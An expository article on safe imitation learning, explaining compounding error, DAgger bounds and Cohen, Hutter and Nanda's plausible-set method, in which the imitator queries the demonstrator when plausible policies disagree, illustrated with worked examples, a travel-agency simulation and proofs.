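# Safe imitation learning with a set of plausible demonstrator policies

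## Imitation learning and uncertainty about the demonstrator

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns to act in place of a demonstrator by observing it. The demonstrator is a person or another system that already does the task. Engineers use imitation learning when the behaviour they want is easier to show than to write down, as with a robot arm or a self-driving car. Cao and Xie (2026) point out in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the standard training of large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, also fits this description.

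An imitator sees only some of the demonstrator's choices, and many different rules could have produced them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible rules, acts by itself only as far as they all agree, and otherwise hands control back to the demonstrator. One of the paper's examples is a sales representative at a software company who deals with potential clients by email. Suppose the company lets an imitator trained on her old emails answer some of the new ones, and it gets her reply wrong once in a thousand times. Even one of those mistakes can lose a client for good.

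### How one mistake leads to others

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which fits a predictor of the action to recorded pairs of situations and actions, much as one would train a classifier of photographs. The theory behind such predictors assumes that the cases they meet in use come from the same source as the training data. An imitator's own actions undermine this assumption. Suppose it grants a discount that the representative would have refused, and the client writes back asking for a second one. The representative's old correspondence contains hardly any emails like that, because she never let a conversation get there. The figure of one in a thousand described her conversations, and there is little reason to expect it to hold in this one. Li and Zhang (2024) describe the same process in general terms in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*. A first mistake leads to a situation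 that the demonstrations do not cover, and the lack of data there leads to the next mistake. The change in the mix of situations is called covariate shift, and the run of mistakes is called compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound how much an imitator's mistakes can add to its total cost. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the imitator's chance of a wrong action, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator meets. The imitator's expected total cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. With ε = 0.001 and a correspondence of 200 emails, the bound allows for an expected 40 more bad emails than the demonstrator would write, whereas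 isolated mistakes would add only 0.2.

Loose mathematics is not to blame for the size of that number. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

This is the formula for a chain in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to correct the error. For the same ε and T, its value is about 17.7.

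Behaviour cloning is offline, meaning that the learner trains on a fixed set of demonstrations and cannot ask for more. In interactive imitation learning, the learner can go back to the demonstrator during training. Ross and colleagues introduced one such method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which starts by cloning an initial batch of demonstrations. In each round, it lets the clone act, records the situations the clone reaches, asks the demonstrator what she would have done in each, adds her answers to the data, and trains a new clone on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations that the imitator's own actions lead to. In tests on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than the earlier methods.

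The guarantee improves to uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The proof uses a series of hybrids, starting with one in which the imitator acts for the whole episode. In each later hybrid, the imitator hands over to the demonstrator one step earlier, until the demonstrator does everything. Each of the T pairs of neighbouring hybrids differs only in who chooses one action. The imitator gets that action wrong with an average probability of ε, and a wrong action adds at most u to the cost.

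How fast uTε grows with T depends on u, and theorists call a task recoverable when u is small. Driving is recoverable because a driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back within seconds, so uTε grows only in proportion to T. The sales representative's job is not recoverable, because she cannot win back a client who has left. Her u may be as large as the number of emails still to come, which would make uTε as bad as T²ε.

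Both bounds are still used. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) starts from them to analyse language-model agents that operate websites. The teacher is another model, which answers only in text and can make errors that a demonstrator choosing actions cannot, such as referring fluently to something on the page that nobody observed.

### Cloning whole episodes

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can avoid the quadratic bound, which had seemed unavoidable in offline learning for more than a decade, if the learner minimises the log-loss. For each action the demonstrator took, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner's policy gave to that action. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss over an episode is the negative logarithm of the probability of the entire sequence of actions. The policy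 with the lowest log-loss is therefore the one that makes the whole demonstrated episodes most probable.

A simple case shows why episode length can then stop mattering. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, always acting the same way in the same situation, and that there are 1,000 deterministic candidates for her policy, one of them correct. A candidate that would disagree with her somewhere in an episode with probability p is consistent with all n recorded episodes with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). After 1,000 episodes, one can be 99 per cent sure that every candidate consistent with the recordings has a p below ln(1,000/0.01)/1,000, or about 1.15 per cent. Until a candidate first disagrees with the demonstrator, its episode unfolds just as hers would, so 1.15 per cent also bounds the chance that an imitator following one of these candidates has a different episode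 from hers. This bound does not depend on the episode length T.

This result depends heavily on its conditions, though. The true policy has to be among the candidates (realizability). The number of candidates must not grow with T, as it would if every step had a separate policy with its own parameters. The total reward for an episode also has to stay within a fixed range. If each email can be worth up to 1, a derailed correspondence can lose as much as T in reward, and the bound again grows with the length of the episode. With a stochastic demonstrator, one who varies her answers, the general bound shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of episodes.

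Later work by Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drops one of these conditions, realizability. They construct cases in which some candidate is close to the demonstrator, yet log-loss cloning returns a policy whose squared error is larger than that candidate's by a factor proportional to T. They measure error in Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Any objective that sums a loss over steps has the same limitation. A different estimator avoids it in principle, but requires a form of optimisation that they consider impractical.

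Continuous actions cause worse problems. The simple argument above relied on candidates that match the demonstrator exactly until they first disagree, and no learner matches a continuous action, such as a steering angle, exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that if the imitator's policy is smooth and deterministic, its error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor exponential in T, even in systems where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially fast.

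In this construction, the learner cannot tell from the data which of two possible worlds is real. Each world has its own demonstrator, whose corrections stabilise that world but not the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds but would imitate the demonstrator poorly, while any policy that imitates well on the demonstrations destabilises one of the worlds. In simulation on such a system, a policy that sent no control signal ended up with less error than every learned policy.

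Some systems allow remedies. Simchowitz and colleagues find that plain cloning works if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible situations, and that it helps to commit to several actions at a time before looking again, a practice called action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. Cao and Xie instead round the continuous actions to a finite list, and show that the rounding error then grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the policy is suitably smooth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the system itself may be unstable, there are problems on which every learner that can only watch fails. Widely spread demonstrations can still make plain cloning work in such systems if the demonstrator's own corrections keep the system stable. *Physical AI* (a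 2026 survey) explains that a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the policy acts, because success depends on whether the demonstrations include the situations that the policy will meet.

### When nothing restarts

All of these results are stated in terms of the number of episodes. A driving agent that gets a new car after every crash is in what Cohen and colleagues call a restarting environment, so it can tolerate DAgger's early rounds, in which a half-trained clone drives. An agent with only one car can't take that risk. A good simulator would help the driving agent, since it could crash there repeatedly, but no simulator covers everything that a software company's clients might write. The sales representative's case has one long history, which gives only one independent episode, and with n = 1 a bound such as ln(1,000/0.01)/n exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

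The remaining option is for the imitator to learn during the only history it has, with the demonstrator on call. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) takes a related approach to shifts in the world's behaviour between training and use, by letting its learner abstain partway through an episode. Cohen and colleagues let the imitator query the demonstrator, who then chooses the action for that step before the imitator resumes. In DAgger, by contrast, the demonstrator comments on situations, but the clone still carries out its own mistaken actions. Querying only helps if the imitator can tell when to ask, which requires some way to represent its uncertainty about the demonstrator.

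### Weighing candidate policies

Cohen and colleagues use a Bayesian account. A history is the record of each action so far, who chose it, and the observation that followed. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action, given the history. A policy can depend on the whole history, not just the latest email, so it can describe a representative who grows more generous towards old clients or changes her style in March. The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of candidate policies and a prior that assigns each candidate a positive weight, with the weights summing to one.

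Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to her action, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again. The result is the posterior. In symbols,

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ),

where aₖ is the action at step k, hₖ is the history before it, and the product runs over the steps at which the demonstrator chose. The imitator's own actions do not count, since they are no evidence about her.

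Suppose a client asks for a discount, and the imitator has three candidate policies for how the representative handles such requests. It queries her, and she declines to give the discount.

| Candidate | Prior | Declines | Grants a discount | Promises a feature the software lacks | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 3/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Generous | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Reckless | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1/6 |

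The products of prior and probability are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They sum to 0.6, and dividing by that sum gives the last column.

When the next client asks for a discount, the imitator could follow the most probable candidate. That is now Firm, though it was a different candidate one email earlier, and following Firm means ignoring half of the posterior weight. If the representative is Reckless, she never grants discounts, but the imitator will grant one request in five.

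The imitator could instead follow the Bayes mixture, which is the average of all candidates weighted by the posterior. The mixture declines with probability 2/3, grants a discount with probability 3/10 and makes the false promise with probability 1/30. This is a sensible forecast of what she will do, but a rather alarming way to act, because the imitator behaves like each candidate with probability equal to that candidate's posterior weight. If she is Firm, she would never make the promise, yet an imitator that answers a hundred such requests from this mixture, without another query to correct the weights, has about a 97 per cent chance of making it at least once.

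The imitator could instead act only where the plausible candidates agree. All three decline with probability at least 0.4, and no other action has nonzero probability under all three, so the imitator declines with probability 0.4 and otherwise asks.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution P departs from another, Q. It is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is large when outcomes that are common under P are very rare under Q. The order of the two distributions matters. If the representative is Firm, the divergence from her policy to the mixture is only about 0.065, but the divergence from the mixture to her policy is infinite, because the mixture sometimes takes actions she never takes. Log-loss training minimizes the divergence from demonstrator to imitator, so it penalizes an imitator for giving low probability to the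 demonstrator's actions. The opposite direction is the relevant one for safety, and Cohen and colleagues bound it. The choice of measure also affects the older question of how error grows with the length T. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (a 2026 paper) argues that, without realizability, this growth depends on whether one uses KL divergence or Hellinger distance.

### The problem to be solved

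Most of the bounds above concern average performance, which can be good even if the imitator occasionally causes a disaster. In the example with 1,000 deterministic candidates, the imitator's episode has a 1.15 per cent chance of departing from the demonstrator's. If one in a million of the demonstrator's correspondences ends in a lawsuit, that guarantee still allows the imitator's to end in lawsuits more than ten thousand times as often.

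Cohen and colleagues instead require that any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time stay unlikely with the imitator in her place. The event could be a lost client, a lawsuit, or something nobody thought to list. The imitator must meet this requirement even though it starts out ignorant of her policy and has only one history in which to learn it. An imitator that queried her at every step would trivially do so but save her no work, so they also require that queries become rare.

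## The plausible set and the rule for acting

An imitator that acts only as far as its plausible candidates agree needs a test of plausibility and a measure of agreement. Cohen and colleagues build both out of the posterior weights. At every step, their imitator goes through the same routine:

1. It ranks the candidate policies by posterior weight, heaviest first.
2. It works down the ranking and keeps a policy if that policy's weight is at least α times the combined weight of the policy itself and all those above it. The threshold α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers fix in advance. The policies that pass form the plausible set.
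3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the plausible set gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with exactly that lowest probability. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the probability left over the imitator queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.
5. If the demonstrator chose, the imitator updates the posterior weights. If the imitator chose, the weights stay as they were.
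6. The world responds, and the action and the response join the history.

Write w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ … for the ranked weights. The policy in place n is plausible if

wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The minimum rule gives action a the probability

m(a) = min π(a | h), taken over all policies π in the plausible set,

and the query probability is

θ = 1 − Σ m(a), summed over all actions.

If the demonstrator's true policy is in the plausible set, m(a) cannot exceed the probability she gives to a, because m(a) is the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives to a.

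If the imitator's own actions also changed the weights in step 5, it could grow more confident in a reply merely by sending it.

### How the threshold works

At most 1/α policies can be plausible, however long the list of candidates. The top n policies each have weight at least wₙ, so their combined weight is at least n × wₙ. For the nth policy to pass the test, wₙ must therefore be at least αn × wₙ, which is possible only if n is at most 1/α. With α = 0.05, the plausible set has at most 20 policies. If one policy fails, all those ranked below it fail too, because they weigh no more and the combined weight grows as each is added.

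This limit is useful because the list may be infinite. Cohen and colleagues give the example of all programs that compute a policy in linear time, meaning time proportional to the length of the input. The prior weight halves with every extra bit of program length. This list covers a huge range of behaviour, and the time limit makes the imitator computable, at least in principle. The weights depend on the programming language, since a policy with a short program in one language may need a long one in another. Cohen and colleagues see no clear criterion for choosing the language.

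The test that Cohen and colleagues use always keeps at least one policy, because the top policy's weight only has to be at least α times itself. A simpler test, which would keep every policy whose weight is at least α, may keep none. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates and α = 0.01, each candidate weighs 0.001 and fails the simpler test. Exactly 100 pass the test that Cohen and colleagues use, and an arbitrary rule for breaking ties decides which. Their test also keeps every policy that the simpler one keeps, since the combined weight cannot exceed one.

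The same example shows the danger of a large α, which excludes 900 candidates before the demonstrator has done anything. The true policy is probably among those excluded. With α = 0.001, all 1,000 would pass. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true policy, a weight the designers can only estimate.

### Three policies and three actions

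Suppose there are three candidate policies, P, Q and R, and three possible actions. Actions A and B are ordinary replies to a client, and C is something drastic, such as cancelling the client's contract.

| Policy | Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Weight after the demonstrator does A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.711 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.276 |
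| R | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.013 |

With α = 0.2, P is in the plausible set, as the top policy always is. Q is also included because its weight of 0.3 exceeds its threshold of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. R is excluded because its weight of 0.1 is below its threshold of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With α = 0.05, R's threshold falls to 0.05, so R is included. The table below compares the resulting behaviour with that of the Bayes mixture, the weighted average of all three policies.

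| Imitator | A | B | C | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule, α = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Minimum rule, α = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bayes mixture | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 |

The mixture cancels the contract 8 per cent of the time. The minimum rule never does so at either threshold, because P gives C zero probability. With R in the plausible set, the imitator takes A, the action that looked safe, only one time in ten, because the demonstrator rarely takes A if R describes her. Most of the rest of the time, it asks her what to do.

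The minimum rule is cautious only because the leftover probability goes to the demonstrator. If the minimum probabilities were instead rescaled to sum to one, the imitator would never ask. At α = 0.05, the minimums of 0.1 and 0.1 would each become 0.5, and the imitator would do B half the time, although no candidate gives B a probability above 0.3.

Suppose the imitator with α = 0.05 asks, and the demonstrator does A. Multiplying the weights by the probabilities of A gives 0.54, 0.21 and 0.01, which sum to 0.76. R now has about 1.3 per cent of the weight, so it fails the test and drops out of the plausible set. If the policies make the same predictions in the next situation, θ falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

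The remaining disagreement takes longer to settle because P and Q are much more alike. If P is right, the imitator needs about 18 more answers on average before Q falls below 5 per cent. At one query every five steps, that takes about 90 steps. The imitator learns only when it asks, and it asks less often as the disagreement shrinks.

A policy that leaves the plausible set keeps its weight and can come back. Suppose R is the true policy, and the demonstrator happened to do A, which has a one in ten chance under R. When she does C at a later query, the weights of P and Q drop to zero and R has all the weight. The imitator makes that later query only because P and Q still disagree. If P alone had remained, θ would be zero and the imitator would never ask again, so R could never come back. The safety of the method therefore depends on keeping the true policy in the plausible set throughout,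 which Cohen and colleagues prove is likely if α is small enough.

### What counts as disagreement

The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the paper, summarizes the idea as "ask for help when plausible stochastic models disagree about probabilities". P and Q agree that A is the demonstrator's most likely action, so an imitator that compared only their best guesses would act without asking. But they assign A different probabilities, so under the minimum rule the imitator queries one time in five.

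The reverse case is a demonstrator who is unpredictable but well understood. Suppose every plausible policy has her open an email with "Dear" half the time and "Hello" the other half. The minimum probabilities are then a half each, so θ is zero and the imitator picks a greeting at random with those probabilities, without asking. It would learn nothing by asking, because every plausible policy gives the same odds.

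With exactly two policies in the plausible set, θ equals their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each action. For P and Q, the differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so θ is 0.2. With more policies, θ is at least as large as the largest such distance between any two of them. Adding a policy to the set can raise θ but never lower it.

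In some earlier imitation learning experiments, the imitator instead switches querying on and off. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Zhang and Cho in which the imitator asks for help when a separate predictor puts its error above a set level. In a 2021 version by Hoque and colleagues, the imitator then keeps asking until the predicted error falls below a second, lower level. This interrupts the demonstrator less often but requires more answers in total. An imitator that switches in this way can go on indefinitely with an error just under its limit and never ask about it. Under the minimum rule, a θ of 0.01 still produces a query about once in a hundred steps, so the demonstrator eventually settles even a slight disagreement if similar situations keep coming up.

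### Deterministic demonstrators and older methods

The rule becomes much simpler if every candidate is deterministic. The minimum for an action is then one if all plausible policies choose it and zero otherwise. The imitator acts if the plausible policies agree and asks otherwise.

Updating is also simpler, because a policy that predicted the wrong action loses all its weight and the others share what it had. If α is no larger than the smallest prior weight, the plausible set is exactly the candidates that have matched every action the demonstrator has shown. Machine-learning theorists call such a set a version space. Each query settles a disagreement between candidates in the set, so it eliminates at least one of them. If there are 1,000 candidates and one of them is correct, the imitator can query at most 999 times, however long it runs.

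The same algorithm is a standard example of "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and a good learner gives the second answer only a limited number of times. When outcomes are random, the learner must estimate a probability to within a fixed tolerance before it may predict. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would abstain at every step until it had told P and Q apart, because they differ by 0.2. In the meantime, an imitator with the minimum rule can act four-fifths of the time, because it uses the part of the probability that P and Q share.

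Query by committee uses disagreement in a more similar way. The learner draws a few hypotheses at random from those that fit the data and asks for the correct answer wherever they differ. It aims to learn from as few answers as possible, and if it fails to ask a question, it usually loses only some information. When an imitator is already at work, a missed question can lead to a cancelled contract. A committee of two, drawn according to the weights of P, Q and R, leaves out R 81 per cent of the time, whereas the plausible set with α = 0.05 always includes R at those weights.

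All these methods are easiest to apply when one wrong prediction is enough to discard a hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues point out that a stochastic demonstrator makes this impossible, and contrast their setting with E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on how a learner can identify a language. Seeing the demonstrator do B doesn't refute P, Q or R, because each gave B some probability. The imitator can only shift the weights, and it needs a threshold to decide when a policy is too unlikely to consider.

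### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation. The demonstrator helps a high-end travel agency choose restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she sends the restaurant team four yes-or-no answers: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. She wants variety from night to night, so she answers at random. The probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. A candidate policy is a list of twelve such probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 candidates.

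Each client wants answers drawn with exactly the demonstrator's probabilities and leaves after noticing that they aren't. In the simulation, a client leaves when the recommendations received so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of four probabilities as under the demonstrator's. A client who should be sent to a Michelin-starred restaurant with probability 1 leaves after the first recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

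The imitator had α = 10⁻¹⁴, and each run lasted 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, it averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client left.

On most steps no client makes a request. All candidates then do nothing, so the imitator also does nothing and has no reason to query the demonstrator. It is therefore fairer to compare the number of queries with the number of requests than with the number of steps. The first client makes a request on a quarter of the steps, and the other two on one step in sixteen each, which gives about 12,288 expected requests per run. The demonstrator thus handled about 4 per cent of requests. The share may be slightly higher, because the posterior weights that Cohen and colleagues print for step 1,000 of one run imply that she had answered the third client only 18 times by then. That count would fit a rate of one step in 64 better,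 which would make the share about 4.5 per cent.

α alone is nearly enough to predict the number of queries. Suppose the true probability of a "yes" is 2/3 and a rival candidate, otherwise correct, puts it at 1/3. Each "yes" from the demonstrator halves the rival's weight relative to the truth, and each "no" doubles it. Two answers in three are "yes", so on average every three answers produce a net effect of one halving. Reducing the relative weight to 10⁻¹⁴ takes about 46.5 halvings, or about 140 answers. Three clients therefore need about 420 answers, and somewhat more in practice, because the imitator keeps asking about a client until it has settled the slowest of the four questions.

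### Inside one run of the simulation

The weights at step 1,000 show how cautious this threshold is. The caption to these weights in Cohen (2021), the preprint of the paper, gives the demonstrator's true probabilities for the second client as 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 1. After the demonstrator had answered this client 44 times, even the most likely alternative to the true probabilities had odds of about 1 in 260,000.

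The answer "no, yes, no, yes" is a request for a photogenic restaurant with a Michelin star but without many vegetarian dishes or unfamiliar specialities. Its true probability is 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 2/9, or about 0.222. One rival policy puts the probability of a "yes" on local specialities at 2/3 instead of 1/3, so it gives this answer a probability of only 1/9. The odds on that rival are about 1 in four million, far above the cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴, so it is in the plausible set. No other plausible policy gives the answer a lower probability, so the imitator gives it a probability of 1/9, or about 0.111, which is half the true probability.

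The printed weights also determine the imitator's other probabilities for this client. Every answer without a star or without Instagram appeal has a minimum of zero, which leaves four possibilities. The last column adds the times when the demonstrator is asked and gives the answer herself.

| Vegetarian / star / local / Instagram | Demonstrator alone | Imitator unaided | Imitator and queries together |
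|---|---|---|---|
| yes / yes / no / yes | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.391 |
| yes / yes / yes / yes | 0.222 | 0.074 | 0.214 |
| no / yes / no / yes | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.251 |
| no / yes / yes / yes | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.144 |
| Total | 1 | 0.370 | 1 |

The unaided probabilities sum to 10/27, so the imitator refers the client's requests to the demonstrator with probability θ = 17/27, or about 0.63. It still asks this often after 44 answers that leave almost no doubt about this client, when the Bayes mixture would be almost exactly right without any help. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator has to take account of rival policies that almost anyone would dismiss.

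The last column also shows a slight distortion. The minimum rule cuts the probability of the most common answer to a quarter of its true value but cuts the probability of the rarest only to two-thirds, and the demonstrator's own answers make up only part of the difference. For now, the client gets the rarest answer about 14 per cent of the time instead of 11. The distortion disappears as the rivals drop out.

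It is not very surprising that no client left. As long as the true policy is in the plausible set, the imitator cannot recommend a restaurant without a star to a client who always needs one, because the true policy gives that recommendation zero probability. An imitator that followed the Bayes mixture from the first request, with equal weights on all candidates, would recommend a restaurant without a star one time in three, and the client would leave as soon as it did. This comparison is only a calculation, since Cohen and colleagues do not report a run with any other learner. Clients could still leave because a run of unlucky recommendations looked wrong, as they occasionally might with the demonstrator. If each of the 60 clients across the 20 runs had a 5 per cent chance of leaving, there would be a chance of about 1 in 20 that none did.

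The simulation is also easy in several ways. The true policy is on the list, the demonstrator never changes her habits, and because each of the twelve probabilities is independent of the others, a program can track them separately instead of storing half a million weights. Requests arrive at random regardless of the imitator's earlier recommendations, so a poor recommendation can lose the agency a client but cannot lead the imitator into an unfamiliar conversation, as the unwise discount does in the sales representative's correspondence. The test confirms that the rule can run on a sizeable list of candidates and that its queries become less frequent at a very cautious threshold, but it never exposes the imitator to compounding error.

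## Why the rule keeps unlikely events unlikely

No client left in the travel agency simulation, but a simulation covers only one demonstrator and one kind of mishap. Cohen and colleagues prove a result about every event whose occurrence can be determined from a record of actions and observations. With high probability, the true policy never leaves the plausible set. While it remains there, no action is much more likely with the imitator in charge than with the demonstrator. Over a long history, these small increases in probability multiply, so the proof has to limit their product. This step works in principle, but the numbers it produces are too extreme to be of much practical use.

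### The true policy's weight rarely collapses

The proof tracks 1/v, where v is the true policy's current posterior weight. This quantity starts at 1/w, where w is the true policy's prior weight, and grows when the evidence happens to favor other policies over the true one.

When the imitator acts, the weights stay as they are, and so does 1/v. When the demonstrator takes action a, Bayes' rule multiplies v by π*(a)/M(a), where π*(a) is the probability that the true policy gives to a and M(a) is the probability that the Bayes mixture gives to it. The inverse therefore changes by the factor M(a)/π*(a). She takes action a with probability π*(a), so the average of this factor is

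Σ π*(a) × M(a)/π*(a) = Σ M(a),

summed over the actions she takes with nonzero probability. The mixture's probabilities for those actions sum to at most one, so 1/v never rises on average.

The three-policy example from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose Q is the true policy. Its weight v is 0.3, so the inverse 1/v is about 3.33. With probability 0.7 the demonstrator does A, which lowers Q's weight to 0.276 and raises the inverse to 3.62. With probability 0.3 she does B, which raises the weight to 0.5625 and lowers the inverse to 1.78. The average inverse is then 3.07, lower than 3.33 because the mixture assigns 8 per cent of its probability to C, which Q never does.

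By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. This limits the chance of a collapse at any single step, but the imitator needs protection across all steps, and a 1 per cent chance at each of 1,000 steps could add up to near certainty. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) presents Ville's inequality as the counterpart of Markov's for a whole sequence. It applies to supermartingales, which are quantities that never rise on average. A nonnegative supermartingale has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value.

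*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this by treating the inverse weight as the price of a share. If the price never rises on average, nobody can expect to profit from buying the share. An investor who bought at the start and sold as soon as the price had risen a hundredfold would expect a profit if such a rise had a probability above 1 per cent, so the probability must be 1 per cent or less.

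For v to fall to α, 1/v has to grow from 1/w to 1/α, a factor of w/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most α/w. Any policy with a weight above α is in the plausible set, so the true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

With w = 0.01 and α = 10⁻⁴, the chance of failure is at most 1 per cent. In the travel agency simulation, α was 10⁻¹⁴, and if all 531,441 candidates started with equal weight, the chance of failure was at most about one in 190 million. In the three-policy example with α = 0.2 and Q true, the bound α/w is two-thirds, which guarantees little. If the demonstrator does A at the first three queries, which has a probability of 0.343, Q drops out of the plausible set and can never return, because only P is left.

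### How general and how tight this result is

The proof works for any way of deciding when to ask that depends only on the history so far, and it does not use the minimum rule. The prior does not have to be accurate either. The probability of 1 − α/w refers to the actual demonstrator, whoever she is, and a poor prior matters only because it makes w small.

Statisticians use the same fact for a different purpose. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, draw balls from an urn and compute a range of plausible values for the number of green balls after every draw. They keep each value whose posterior weight is more than 5 per cent of its prior weight. With 95 per cent probability, all of the resulting ranges contain the true number. In one run with 650 green and 350 red balls, 61 draws were enough to conclude that green was the majority. A prior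 that gave the true number almost no weight still produced valid ranges, though wider ones.

An imitator could also use this test, keeping every policy whose weight had not fallen below a fraction δ of its prior weight. The true policy would stay with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the value of w, so the designers would not have to estimate w, as they must to set Cohen and colleagues' threshold. But every candidate would pass at the first step, however many there were, and the imitator would have to satisfy all of them before it could act, whereas Cohen and colleagues' test never keeps more than 1/α policies.

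The limit of α/w is close to the best possible. Bengio and colleagues show this with an example that also works for an imitator. Suppose the true policy has a prior weight of 0.01 and a single rival has the other 0.99. The rival gives the demonstrator's first action a probability of 1 of being A, while the true policy gives A a probability of only 0.0099. The imitator queries the demonstrator with probability 0.9901. If the demonstrator then does A, the weight of the true policy falls just below 10⁻⁴, and with α = 10⁻⁴ it drops out of the plausible set. The chance that the imitator queries and the demonstrator does A is about 0.98 per cent, against a limit of 1 per cent. After that, the imitator will never query again, so if the two policies disagree later, it will follow the rival.

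In less contrived cases the guarantee can be very loose. Bengio and colleagues also ran 10,000 episodes of a game with ten levers, some of them likely to cause an explosion, and 1,024 equally weighted theories about the levers. They recorded how often the most pessimistic plausible theory put a lever's risk at least as high as its true risk. Once α exceeds 1/1,024, the formula 1 − α/w is negative and guarantees nothing, yet the pessimistic estimate was still high enough much of the time. This good overall record came from the safer levers. For levers with a true risk of one half, a large α usually led to an estimate that was too low.

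### A single step

While the true policy is in the plausible set, the minimum rule gives no action more probability than the demonstrator does. An action can also happen because the imitator asks and the demonstrator chooses it, which has probability θπ*(a). The total probability of action a is therefore

m(a) + θπ*(a) ≤ (1 + θ)π*(a).

The table below shows the two contributions for the three-policy example with α = 0.2 and Q true, where θ is 0.2.

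| Action | Demonstrator alone | Imitator unaided | Through queries | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Action A reaches the limit exactly. Q gives A a lower probability than P does, so the minimum rule already gives A its full 0.7, and the queries add to that. The extra probability for A comes from B, which happens about half as often as it would if the demonstrator chose every action.

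With α = 0.05, R is also in the plausible set and the query probability θ rises to 0.8. A higher query probability loosens the limit, so an action can now become up to 1.8 times as likely. But the demonstrator also makes most of the choices herself, so the actual totals, 0.66 for A and 0.34 for B, are closer to her own 0.7 and 0.3 than before.

In the extreme case, every candidate policy is deterministic, and the imitator acts only when all the plausible policies agree. As long as the true policy is among them, the imitator's behaviour is identical to the demonstrator's at every step, yet the limit still allows a factor of two for each query.

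### A whole history

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of all its actions and all the world's responses. The responses cancel when one compares the imitator with the demonstrator, provided that the world and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. What remains is one factor of at most 1 + θ for each step. Since 1 + θ is never more than e^θ,

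(probability with the imitator) / (probability with the demonstrator) ≤ Π(1 + θₖ) ≤ e^(Σθₖ).

Suppose a client leaves for good after ten A replies in a row. If Q is true, the demonstrator gives ten such replies with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 per cent. If the query probability stays at 0.2 and Q stays in the plausible set, the imitator gives them with probability 0.84¹⁰, or about 17.5 per cent. The imitator is 6.2 times as likely as the demonstrator to give them, which is within the limit of e², or about 7.4.

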